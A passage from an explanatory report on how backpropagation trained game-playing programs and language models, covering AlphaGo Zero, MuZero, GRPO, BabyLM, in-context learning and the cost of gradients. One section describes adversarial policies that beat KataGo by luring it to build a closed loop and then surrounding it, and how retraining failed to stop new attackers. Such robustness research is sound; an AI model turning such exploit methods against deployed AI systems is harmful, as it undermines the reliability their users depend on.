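where yₐ is 1 for the move actually played and 0 for all others. If the network gave the played move a probability of 0.3, its error is −0.7 after a win, which makes the move more likely in future, and +0.7 after a loss, which makes it less likely. The winner's blunders get the same encouragement as the winner's good moves. Only over many games does the difference emerge, because good moves turn up more often in wins. One number for the whole game has thus become a separate error for every output, and the backward recursion turns those into a separate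 error for every hidden unit.

The value network was trained to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, a search program used the policy network to narrow down the moves to examine and the value network to evaluate the positions they led to. The program also played quick games to the end from those positions and counted the results.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and no quick playouts. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and the search became part of the training. For each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one started at the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

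Q + c P √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search toward moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the search reached a new position, the program ran the network once and averaged the resulting v into Q for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the moves with the most visits were usually much better than the network's first choices, because the search had examined positions several moves ahead.

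Silver and colleagues used those visits as labels. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for a position is

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

where z is the eventual result for the player to move and πₐ is the search's probability for move a (early in a game, its share of the visits). Differentiating gives an error of 2(v − z) at the value output and pₐ − πₐ at the output for each move. A made-up position with three legal moves shows the effect.

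| Move | Network's probability p | Share of search visits π | Error p − π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |

Gradient descent makes B more likely and the other two less likely, whoever wins the game. If the network estimated a value of 0.2 and the player then lost, the value error is 2 × (0.2 + 1) = 2.4, and training lowers the estimate. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better labels.

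After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It discovered standard corner sequences without human examples, but was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost when the two played.

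### The same method without the rules

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It searched far more selectively than conventional programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat, searched 70 million.

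AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were given the rules and used them to work out the positions in their search, while MuZero had to learn a substitute. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and the reward after a given move, and the third produces move probabilities and a value. The search then runs on hidden states alone. Training compares the predictions along a sequence of moves with the search's choices, the rewards and the later results, and passes the errors back through the whole sequence, as with the recurrent networks of 1986. A hidden state need not resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the board games and set new records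 on Atari. Because it applies its prediction step repeatedly, it is not a feedforward network as a whole.

### How much was the network, and how much the search?

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by having it play its most probable move. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
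|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was almost as strong as the program that beat the European champion, although that program had only five seconds a move in this test. The network's rating implies that it would win about one game in 50 against the version that beat Lee Sedol. Search raised the rating by 2,130 points. If the scale held over so wide a gap, the network alone would beat the full system about once in 200,000 games. In 2017, a network could play very strong Go with a single forward pass per move, but it needed search to reach a superhuman level.

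The network's design also mattered. With the training games and loss held fixed, replacing AlphaGo's older convolutional layers with residual ones added over 600 points, and merging its two networks into one added roughly another 600.

Later chess networks came closer to doing without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that Google DeepMind trained to predict how Stockfish would evaluate moves. It had 270 million parameters (weights and biases) and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The paper claims grandmaster strength only against human opponents, and the network did not fully match Stockfish. Networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, play even better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a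 15-layer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level in a single pass.

Search is still part of the explanation. Stockfish searched to produce the transformer's labels, and Leela's networks learned from games played with search. Training compressed the results of this extensive search into weights that can give an answer at once. Adding search during play still helps. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with search, on a scale that is not comparable with Lichess ratings.

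DQN is the clearest case of a feedforward network reaching human level at games, because it used no search in training or in play. TD-Gammon is the next clearest, because its first version looked only one move ahead.

### How much practice they needed

Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would finish 146,000 games, more than almost anyone plays. For Atari, the natural comparison is the tester's two hours of practice per game.

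| System | Practice | Multiple of the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw positions only | 200,000 games | 1.4 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | about 1.5 million games | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 4.9 million games | 34 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | 199 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 301 |
| DQN, each Atari game | about 38 days | 460 |
| MuZero, each Atari game | 20 billion frames, or about 10 years | 46,000 |

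The original AlphaGo doesn't fit in the table because it learned from human games before playing against itself. The figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero leave out positions they examined only in search. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run included about 1.6 trillion simulations, at 1,600 simulations a move and perhaps 200 moves a game.

The comparison disadvantages the networks in one respect, because they started from random weights. The Atari tester already knew how to see and what a ladder or a ball is, and Go players study books that draw on centuries of other people's games. How much of the gap this head start explains matters for any comparison with brains.

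### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a chain of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surround the loop. KataGo treated the loop as safe until it could no longer be saved.

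*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack still worked when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates the doomed loop as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, examining more positions only repeats the same mistake. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

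One objection to the adversarial photographs described earlier is that nobody can run the same attack on a person. That objection doesn't apply here, because the attack consists of legal moves on an ordinary board, and people can see the danger that the program misses. The programs did beat professionals, but in the kinds of position that arise when both sides try to play well.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from those attacks too, but another new attacker, using a larger loop, won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of the convolutional network.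 These measures stopped some known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. KataGo has kept training since, so the 2024 win rates do not carry over to the 2026 versions. The results show that training against one loop at a time had not taught the network the general rule, which a person grasps after seeing a single example.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

All the systems so far practised the game on which people judged them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests players on games they have never met. Each one appears as a coloured grid with no instructions, and the player has to find out by acting what the moves do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) gives the scoring rule. A completed level earns

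min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the baseline set by first-time human players and a is the number the program took. Later levels carry more weight, and the total for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The square is severe. A program that finished every level but always took 26% more actions than the baseline would score only 63%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose AI model scored 0.50% at launch. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported near-perfect results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores the foundation released on 4 December.

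| Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The alternative keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The surrounding software, or harness, supplies no knowledge of the games and keeps only what the model has already worked out, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness for the higher score. Human players remember their own reasoning too, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester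 on 96% of levels.

The low scores in March were probably due as much to the format as to an inability to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. But the text versions leave out some of the spatial puzzles, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves.

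DQN had to change its weights over weeks of play to learn a game, but these models' weights stay fixed during the test. They keep what they discover about a game in the text and stored reasoning that they carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Backpropagation had already shaped the weights that make this possible, in training that began with predicting text.

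## How did the same rule produce language models?

Game-playing programs had to convert wins and losses into targets before backpropagation could start. Text needs no conversion, because each word is the target for a prediction from the words before it. Pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model, relies on this. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model gives probabilities for the missing words, and how training compares them with the actual words, computes a loss and adjusts the weights. Nobody has to label the examples, so the amount of training data is limited only by the amount of text available.

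### An error at every word

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The examples here use whole words. The top layer computes a total zₐ for every word a in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The loss, known as cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It is zero if that probability was 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

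Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives L = −z(correct word) + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). Differentiating with respect to each total then gives the error at the output:

δₐ = pₐ − yₐ

where yₐ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four words, and the text "The kettle is on the" continues with "stove".

| Word | Probability | Error | Probability after one step |
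|---|---|---|---|
| stove (correct) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.44 |
| table | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.30 |
| floor | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.16 |
| moon | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.09 |

The wrong words have errors too, and the largest of these is for "table", the word the model rated most likely. If each total moves by the size of its error in the opposite direction, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.81, as the last column shows. In practice, training can move the totals only by changing the weights below them.

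### One backward pass through a transformer

The program trains the network on many words at once. It feeds in a long stretch of text, say 1,000 words, and blocks each position from using later ones, so that no prediction can draw on the word being predicted. One forward pass then produces 1,000 predictions, each with its own loss and output errors, and one backward pass propagates all of those errors through the network.

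Most of a transformer layer consists of ordinary weighted sums, to which the backward recursion applies unchanged. Attention adds a step. Position t collects information from itself and earlier positions s as

oₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ vₛ

where vₛ is the list of numbers that position s offers and αₜₛ is the share of attention that t gives it. If the error arriving at oₜ is δₜ, the chain rule gives vₛ the error

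Σₜ αₜₛ δₜ

Backpropagation therefore assigns each position part of the error from every later prediction that used it. A bad prediction at word 900 can change how the network processes word 3. How much each prediction draws on each earlier position also depends on weights, and backpropagation adjusts these too, so the model learns which positions to use.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so, as in a convolutional network, their gradients add up, here over the whole text.

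### One score for a whole answer

A model that predicts text well will also reproduce common mistakes. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and receives a score for each. *HDPO* (2026) traces the method from training on human feedback, which taught models to follow instructions, to mathematics, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program can often do the scoring, which makes it possible to score answers in bulk. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests for code, answer checkers and theorem provers as examples.

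One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) sets out. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a checker gives each a reward r, and the program computes the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Leaving aside GRPO's limits on how far one update can go, the error at the output for each word of an answer is

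δₐ = A (pₐ − yₐ)

where yₐ now marks the word the model chose. This is the rule that AlphaGo's policy network used, with the advantage in place of the win or loss. If the model had given its chosen word a probability of 0.2, the error is −1.39 in the correct answer and +0.46 in a wrong one.

From there the backward pass gives each hidden unit its own error, as it did in AlphaGo. Backpropagation works out how every weight affected the probability of the chosen words, and the score only determines whether to raise or lower that probability, and by how much. (Evolution strategies, which researchers have also used to tune language models, do without this step.)

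Backpropagation does not identify which words in an answer deserve the credit. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) gives the example of a wrong answer that is mostly sound but goes wrong at one step, where GRPO penalises the sound steps as much as the mistake. *RISE* (2026) calls this a credit assignment bottleneck. One remedy is to check each step, as in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), where the proof checker Lean supplies a signal for each step of a proof as well as for the whole.

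The network also learns nothing when the scores are all the same. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that if every answer in the group is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining gets it to the point where some of its answers are right. It can do this because it gives the network thousands of separate errors on a text, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a text of the same length.

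### What the models could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. The same account contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

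Progress on software tasks is usually measured by the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

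The same evaluators found the models weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This fits how the models learn, because an automatic checker can score a proof or a program but not a research idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

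As in Go, a single pass through the network is only part of the system. Language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each word takes another pass.

### How many words does a child need?

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by age five. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a higher figure of about 50 million words by age five, when children process sentence structure much as adults do. Large language models typically train on trillions of words. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need more than 140,000 years to hear one trillion.

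The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a number of words closer to what a child hears. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. BLiMP, a standard test, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues compared the results so far.

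| Learner | Training text | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, predicts the next word | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, best of those compared | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| One adult | | about 90% |
| 20 adults, answers combined | | 96% |

So a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But GPT-BERT had advantages no child has. It learned partly by predicting missing words from the words on both sides, and it trained on the same texts repeatedly. Only about a tenth of its training text was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection that another language model wrote after training on far more text.

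The gap widens on constructions that children rarely hear yet master, which are central to the old debate over whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with the questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models do not refute the case for inborn grammar, but that the results don't prove it either.

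Training on more text improves a model's knowledge more than its grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on little text came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, though Llama was trained on far more text. All of them scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Yang and colleagues reproduce the 10-million-word standings of 8 September 2026, which show the same unevenness. The ten leading entries they list scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%.

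A child learns what a kettle does by watching one, so a model that has only read 10 million words starts such a test at a disadvantage unrelated to its learning rule. Adding pictures has not yet closed the gap. No entry in the 2024 contest beat the organisers' own baselines for learning from text and images together, though they now suspect that the image data they supplied limited the entrants' results.

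GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer a deeper difference between children and language models, in how they compute. One type of test is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and, as they acknowledge, linguists disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters to the children themselves. The shortage of data does show that children learn language far more efficiently than any of these networks, but not whether their advantage comes from a better learning rule, a better starting point or richer experience.

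### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A large language model can often answer a question that uses invented words if the prompt defines them, even though the words were not in its training data. This ability, called in-context learning, let the models in the previous section work out unfamiliar puzzle games. In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so what the model learns is lost when the prompt is removed.

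The ability to learn in context appears during pretraining without anyone programming it in, because text is full of passages where earlier examples help to predict what comes next. It takes a lot of text, however. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained for the BabyLM contest do not learn robustly in context. They cite evidence that the attention patterns this learning requires form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than the contest allows even counting repeated readings.

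Some researchers have proposed that in-context learning is itself gradient descent, carried out in the activities during the forward pass. The argument starts from a simple case. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new x. A learner outside the network could fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on the loss ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction is

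η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

An attention layer without softmax can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ and uses the products to weight the yᵢ. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.1, the first step predicts 3. Further layers can take further steps, which predict 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching the correct answer, 6.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives this construction and reports that small transformers trained on simple regression problems learn it. Those with several layers learn an accelerated version. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that the best possible weights for a single layer of this kind carry out one step of gradient descent, adjusted to the spread of the data. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to sorting examples into categories.

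*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues from other experiments on the same kind of problem that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. In the example above, the gradient at w = 0 is −10 and the curvature is 5, so subtracting −10/5 from w gives the exact answer, w = 2, in one step. In the paper's experiments, the transformers' predictions improved from layer to layer about as fast as a second-order method's, and much faster than gradient descent's. The difference matters little for this report's larger question, because on such a problem a second-order step also moves downhill on the loss and so counts as gradient-following.

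The more serious doubt is whether this applies to real language models, which learn from text and not from millions of regression problems. A 2023 paper by Damai Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent, partly because putting examples in the prompt and training on those examples changed the models' activities in similar ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) repeated such comparisons and found that untrained models, which cannot learn in context, got similar scores. It also argued that a model cannot be backpropagating through its own layers as it reads, because no errors travel backward during a forward pass. A position paper, *Do pretrained Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?*, added that changing the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently.

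*Learning without training* (2025) makes a more general claim, that a prompt acts like a temporary change of weights. If the context adds d to the activities h that enter a layer with weights W, then

W(h + d) = (W + ΔW) h, with ΔW = (Wd) hᵀ / |h|²

The equation is exact, but it holds for any d, even one that makes the answer worse, so it doesn't by itself show that the model is descending a gradient.

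There is therefore good evidence that transformers can learn to run something like gradient descent on small regression problems, but the evidence that language models do so on ordinary text is weak. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of the theories, includes one alternative proposal, that models average over all the hypotheses that fit the examples so far. On linear regression, this averaging and gradient descent can give nearly the same predictions, so researchers often can't tell from a model's answers alone which one it is using.

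## How much of the success is owed to the learning rule?

All these networks were trained with backpropagation, which a *Nature* paper described in 1986. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says the paper set off a wave of enthusiasm for neural networks because people realised they could now train deeper ones. The enthusiasm later faded. Geoffrey Hinton recalled in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that many researchers turned to support vector machines, which draw the boundary between two categories with the widest possible margin. These took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. Deep networks took over only after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

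Backpropagation was available for 26 years before networks trained with it succeeded, so it can't be the whole explanation. It could still be indispensable, and the main argument that it is concerns the amount of computation learning requires.

### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to find a gradient is to nudge each weight in turn, run the network again and see how much the loss changes. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* that this takes one extra forward pass per weight.

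Backpropagation computes how the error changes with every weight in a single backward pass. In a plain layer, the forward pass does one multiplication per weight, the weight times the activity it carries. The backward pass does two, one to pass the error down and one to get the weight's own gradient. A forward and a backward pass together take about as much computation as three forward passes, however many weights there are. For computer programs in general, Baydin and colleagues put the computation at less than six times that of running the original program, and typically two to three times. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe and calls it the cheap gradient principle. The drawback is memory use, because the computer has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of the forward pass.

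Could a random nudge to all the weights at once do as well? Let v be a list of N random numbers, one per weight, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights move a tiny distance along v, the loss changes at the rate g·v, where g is the gradient. That is a single number, and one extra forward pass is enough to measure it. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, showed how to compute it exactly, without a backward pass, and used (g·v)v as an estimate of the gradient. For weight i the estimate is

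gᵢvᵢ² + vᵢ Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ  (summed over all the other weights j)

vᵢ² averages 1 and vᵢvⱼ averages 0, so the estimate is right on average. But in any single trial, the second term adds in the effects of every other weight.

To see how large the error is, note that the bell curve favours no direction, so we can turn the axes until g points along the first one. Then g·v = |g|v₁, and the squared length of the estimate is

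|g|² v₁² Σᵢ vᵢ²

The average of v₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other N − 1 products averages 1, so the mean squared length is (N + 2)|g|². Because the estimate averages out to g, its mean squared error is smaller than this by |g|², which leaves

(N + 1)|g|²

Averaging n independent trials divides this by n. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula that also covers other kinds of random numbers. Which kind is used hardly matters. For example, nudging every weight by plus or minus the same amount only lowers N + 1 to N − 1.

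The two-weight network from the first section had the gradient (−0.32, −0.40). The nudge (1, 1) gives the estimate (−0.72, −0.72), and the nudge (1, −1) gives (0.08, −0.08). The average of the two estimates equals the gradient, but following the second estimate alone would lower the first weight, which should rise.

With a billion weights, the error in one estimate is typically about 31,600 times as long as the gradient. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) says that more weights mean larger steps in worse directions. For illustration, the table uses a forward pass of one millisecond.

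| Method, for one billion weights | Cost in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, exact gradient | about 3 | 3 milliseconds |
| Nudging one weight at a time | 1 billion | 12 days |
| Random nudges, error as long as the gradient | 1 billion | 12 days |
| Random nudges, error a tenth as long | 100 billion | 3 years |

But training doesn't need an accurate gradient at every step, so it is fairer to compare how fast the loss falls. Suppose the loss curves upward equally in all directions, with curvature h. If g is the true gradient and η the step size, a step of −ηu changes the loss by −η g·u + ½hη²|u|². When u is the true gradient, the best step lowers the loss by |g|²/2h. When u is the random estimate, g·u still averages |g|², but |u|² averages (N + 2)|g|². The best step size and the expected progress are therefore both smaller by a factor of N + 2, so taking many small noisy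 steps takes as long as averaging the noise away first.

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked out the same comparison for a network with a single layer of weights and confirmed it by simulation. With 20 inputs and 25 outputs, and so 500 weights, nudging the weights at random is about 500 times slower than gradient descent at its best speed. They also found that all three methods they studied learn at the same rate if the steps are small enough, but the steps then have to suit the slowest method, which keeps gradient descent far below the speed it could reach.

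Their third method, node perturbation, nudges the outputs of the units instead of the weights. The gradient for a weight is the receiving unit's error times the sending unit's activity, which is already known, so only the errors have to be estimated. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 unknown errors, so the slowdown is a thousandfold instead of a millionfold. Hübotter and colleagues note that much of this advantage can disappear when a program nudges several layers at once, or when the network uses the same weights in many places, as convolutional networks do.

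The factor N is also a worst case. If curvature differs between directions, N + 2 becomes

2 + (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / (curvature along the gradient)

If a loss curves equally in 1,000 directions and is flat in all the others, random methods are slower by a factor of about 1,000, even with a billion weights. Werfel and colleagues make the same point, that random methods do better when a problem has fewer dimensions than it seems to. So the argument that these methods learn too slowly is strong for a network that must learn everything from random weights, but weaker for one that needs only a small adjustment.

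### Why it took until 2012

Backpropagation already had the same computational advantage over its rivals in 1986. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list Hinton's four reasons why its success was delayed. Labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong function inside the units. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton had said the data sets were hundreds of times too small and the computers thousands of times too slow, so the figures are rough.

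AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, which were made for drawing video games and do many multiplications at once. On machines a million times slower, training would have taken about 15,000 years. AlexNet also needed ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had in the 1980s.

Hinton's other two reasons concern the backward pass itself. Units in the networks of the 1980s usually passed their totals through the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is f(1 − f), which is never more than 0.25. The backward recursion multiplies the error by this slope at every layer. In a chain of 20 units joined by weights of 1, the error at the bottom is at most

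0.25²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000009

times the error at the top. This is the vanishing gradient problem. A bottom weight near 1 would never move at all, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away changes that small. Weights of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but only while every total stays near zero. At a total of 4 the slope is just 0.018, and the product per layer is 0.07.

The first remedy that worked well was to choose better starting weights. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time, without labels. Researchers then started backpropagation from the weights this produced, but simpler remedies soon made this step unnecessary.

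ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for positive totals, so a unit that is on passes its error down undiminished. About half the units are off at the start, though, and pass down nothing. If each unit feeds n others through random weights with variance s², the mean squared error signal changes at each layer by a factor of

n s² / 2

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* sets s² to 2/n, which makes this factor 1. Halving s² would shrink the error about a thousandfold over 20 layers, while doubling s² would make the error grow by as much and training become unstable.

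Good starting weights do not stay balanced, since training changes them. Batch normalisation corrects the balance throughout training. It rescales each unit's totals across a batch of examples to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a scale and offset that the network learns. Residual connections add a layer's input x to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) and its slope is 1 + F′. Over 20 layers with F′ = 0.05, the product of the slopes is about 2.7, compared with about 10⁻²⁶ if the layers computed F(x) alone.

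Each of these fixes, from ReLU to the residual connection, helps errors get through the backward pass in usable form. Researchers found them by watching backpropagation fail and adjusting the network until it worked. By 2015 the learning rule and the network design suited each other, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. Design alone can make a large difference. In AlphaGo Zero, two changes to the network added more than 1,200 rating points with the learning rule held fixed.

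### Why descent in a large network rarely gets stuck

Gradient descent only goes downhill, so it can get stuck in the first hollow it meets. This happens to the two-weight network if its first weight starts below zero, because ReLU turns the hidden unit off, both gradients are zero and the network never learns. A single active unit is enough to let the error through, and with 20 hidden units and random starting weights, the chance that all the units start turned off is about one in a million.

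The same example shows why there are so many solutions. The network gives the right answer whenever its two weights are positive and multiply to 1, so the perfect fits form a curve rather than a single point. In general, a network with far more weights than training examples has a vast, connected range of weight settings that fit the data.

High dimensions also make local minima rare. A point where the gradient is zero traps gradient descent only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one zero-gradient point in 10³⁰ would be a trap. Real curvatures are not independent, so this figure can't be taken literally. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarises stronger results for some simplified problems, showing that certain losses have no local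 minima worse than the global minimum and that gradient-based methods can therefore minimise them easily.

No such theorem covers a large language model, and there is good reason to doubt that size alone guarantees success. *Thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* argues that training should be hopeless in the general case, and that it succeeds because engineers keep adjusting their networks until they no longer face that case. The history of residual networks supports this. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. A better solution had to exist, because the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and used its extra layers to pass the signals on unchanged. Gradient descent didn't find it, even though the gradients had not vanished, since these networks already used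 batch normalisation. Residual connections solved the problem by making the layers start from passing the signal on unchanged.

### What scaling laws add

Once researchers could train large networks reliably, they found that the benefit of size followed a regular pattern, now known as a scaling law. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, for the finding that larger networks tend to do better on new data. A common form of the law is

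L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

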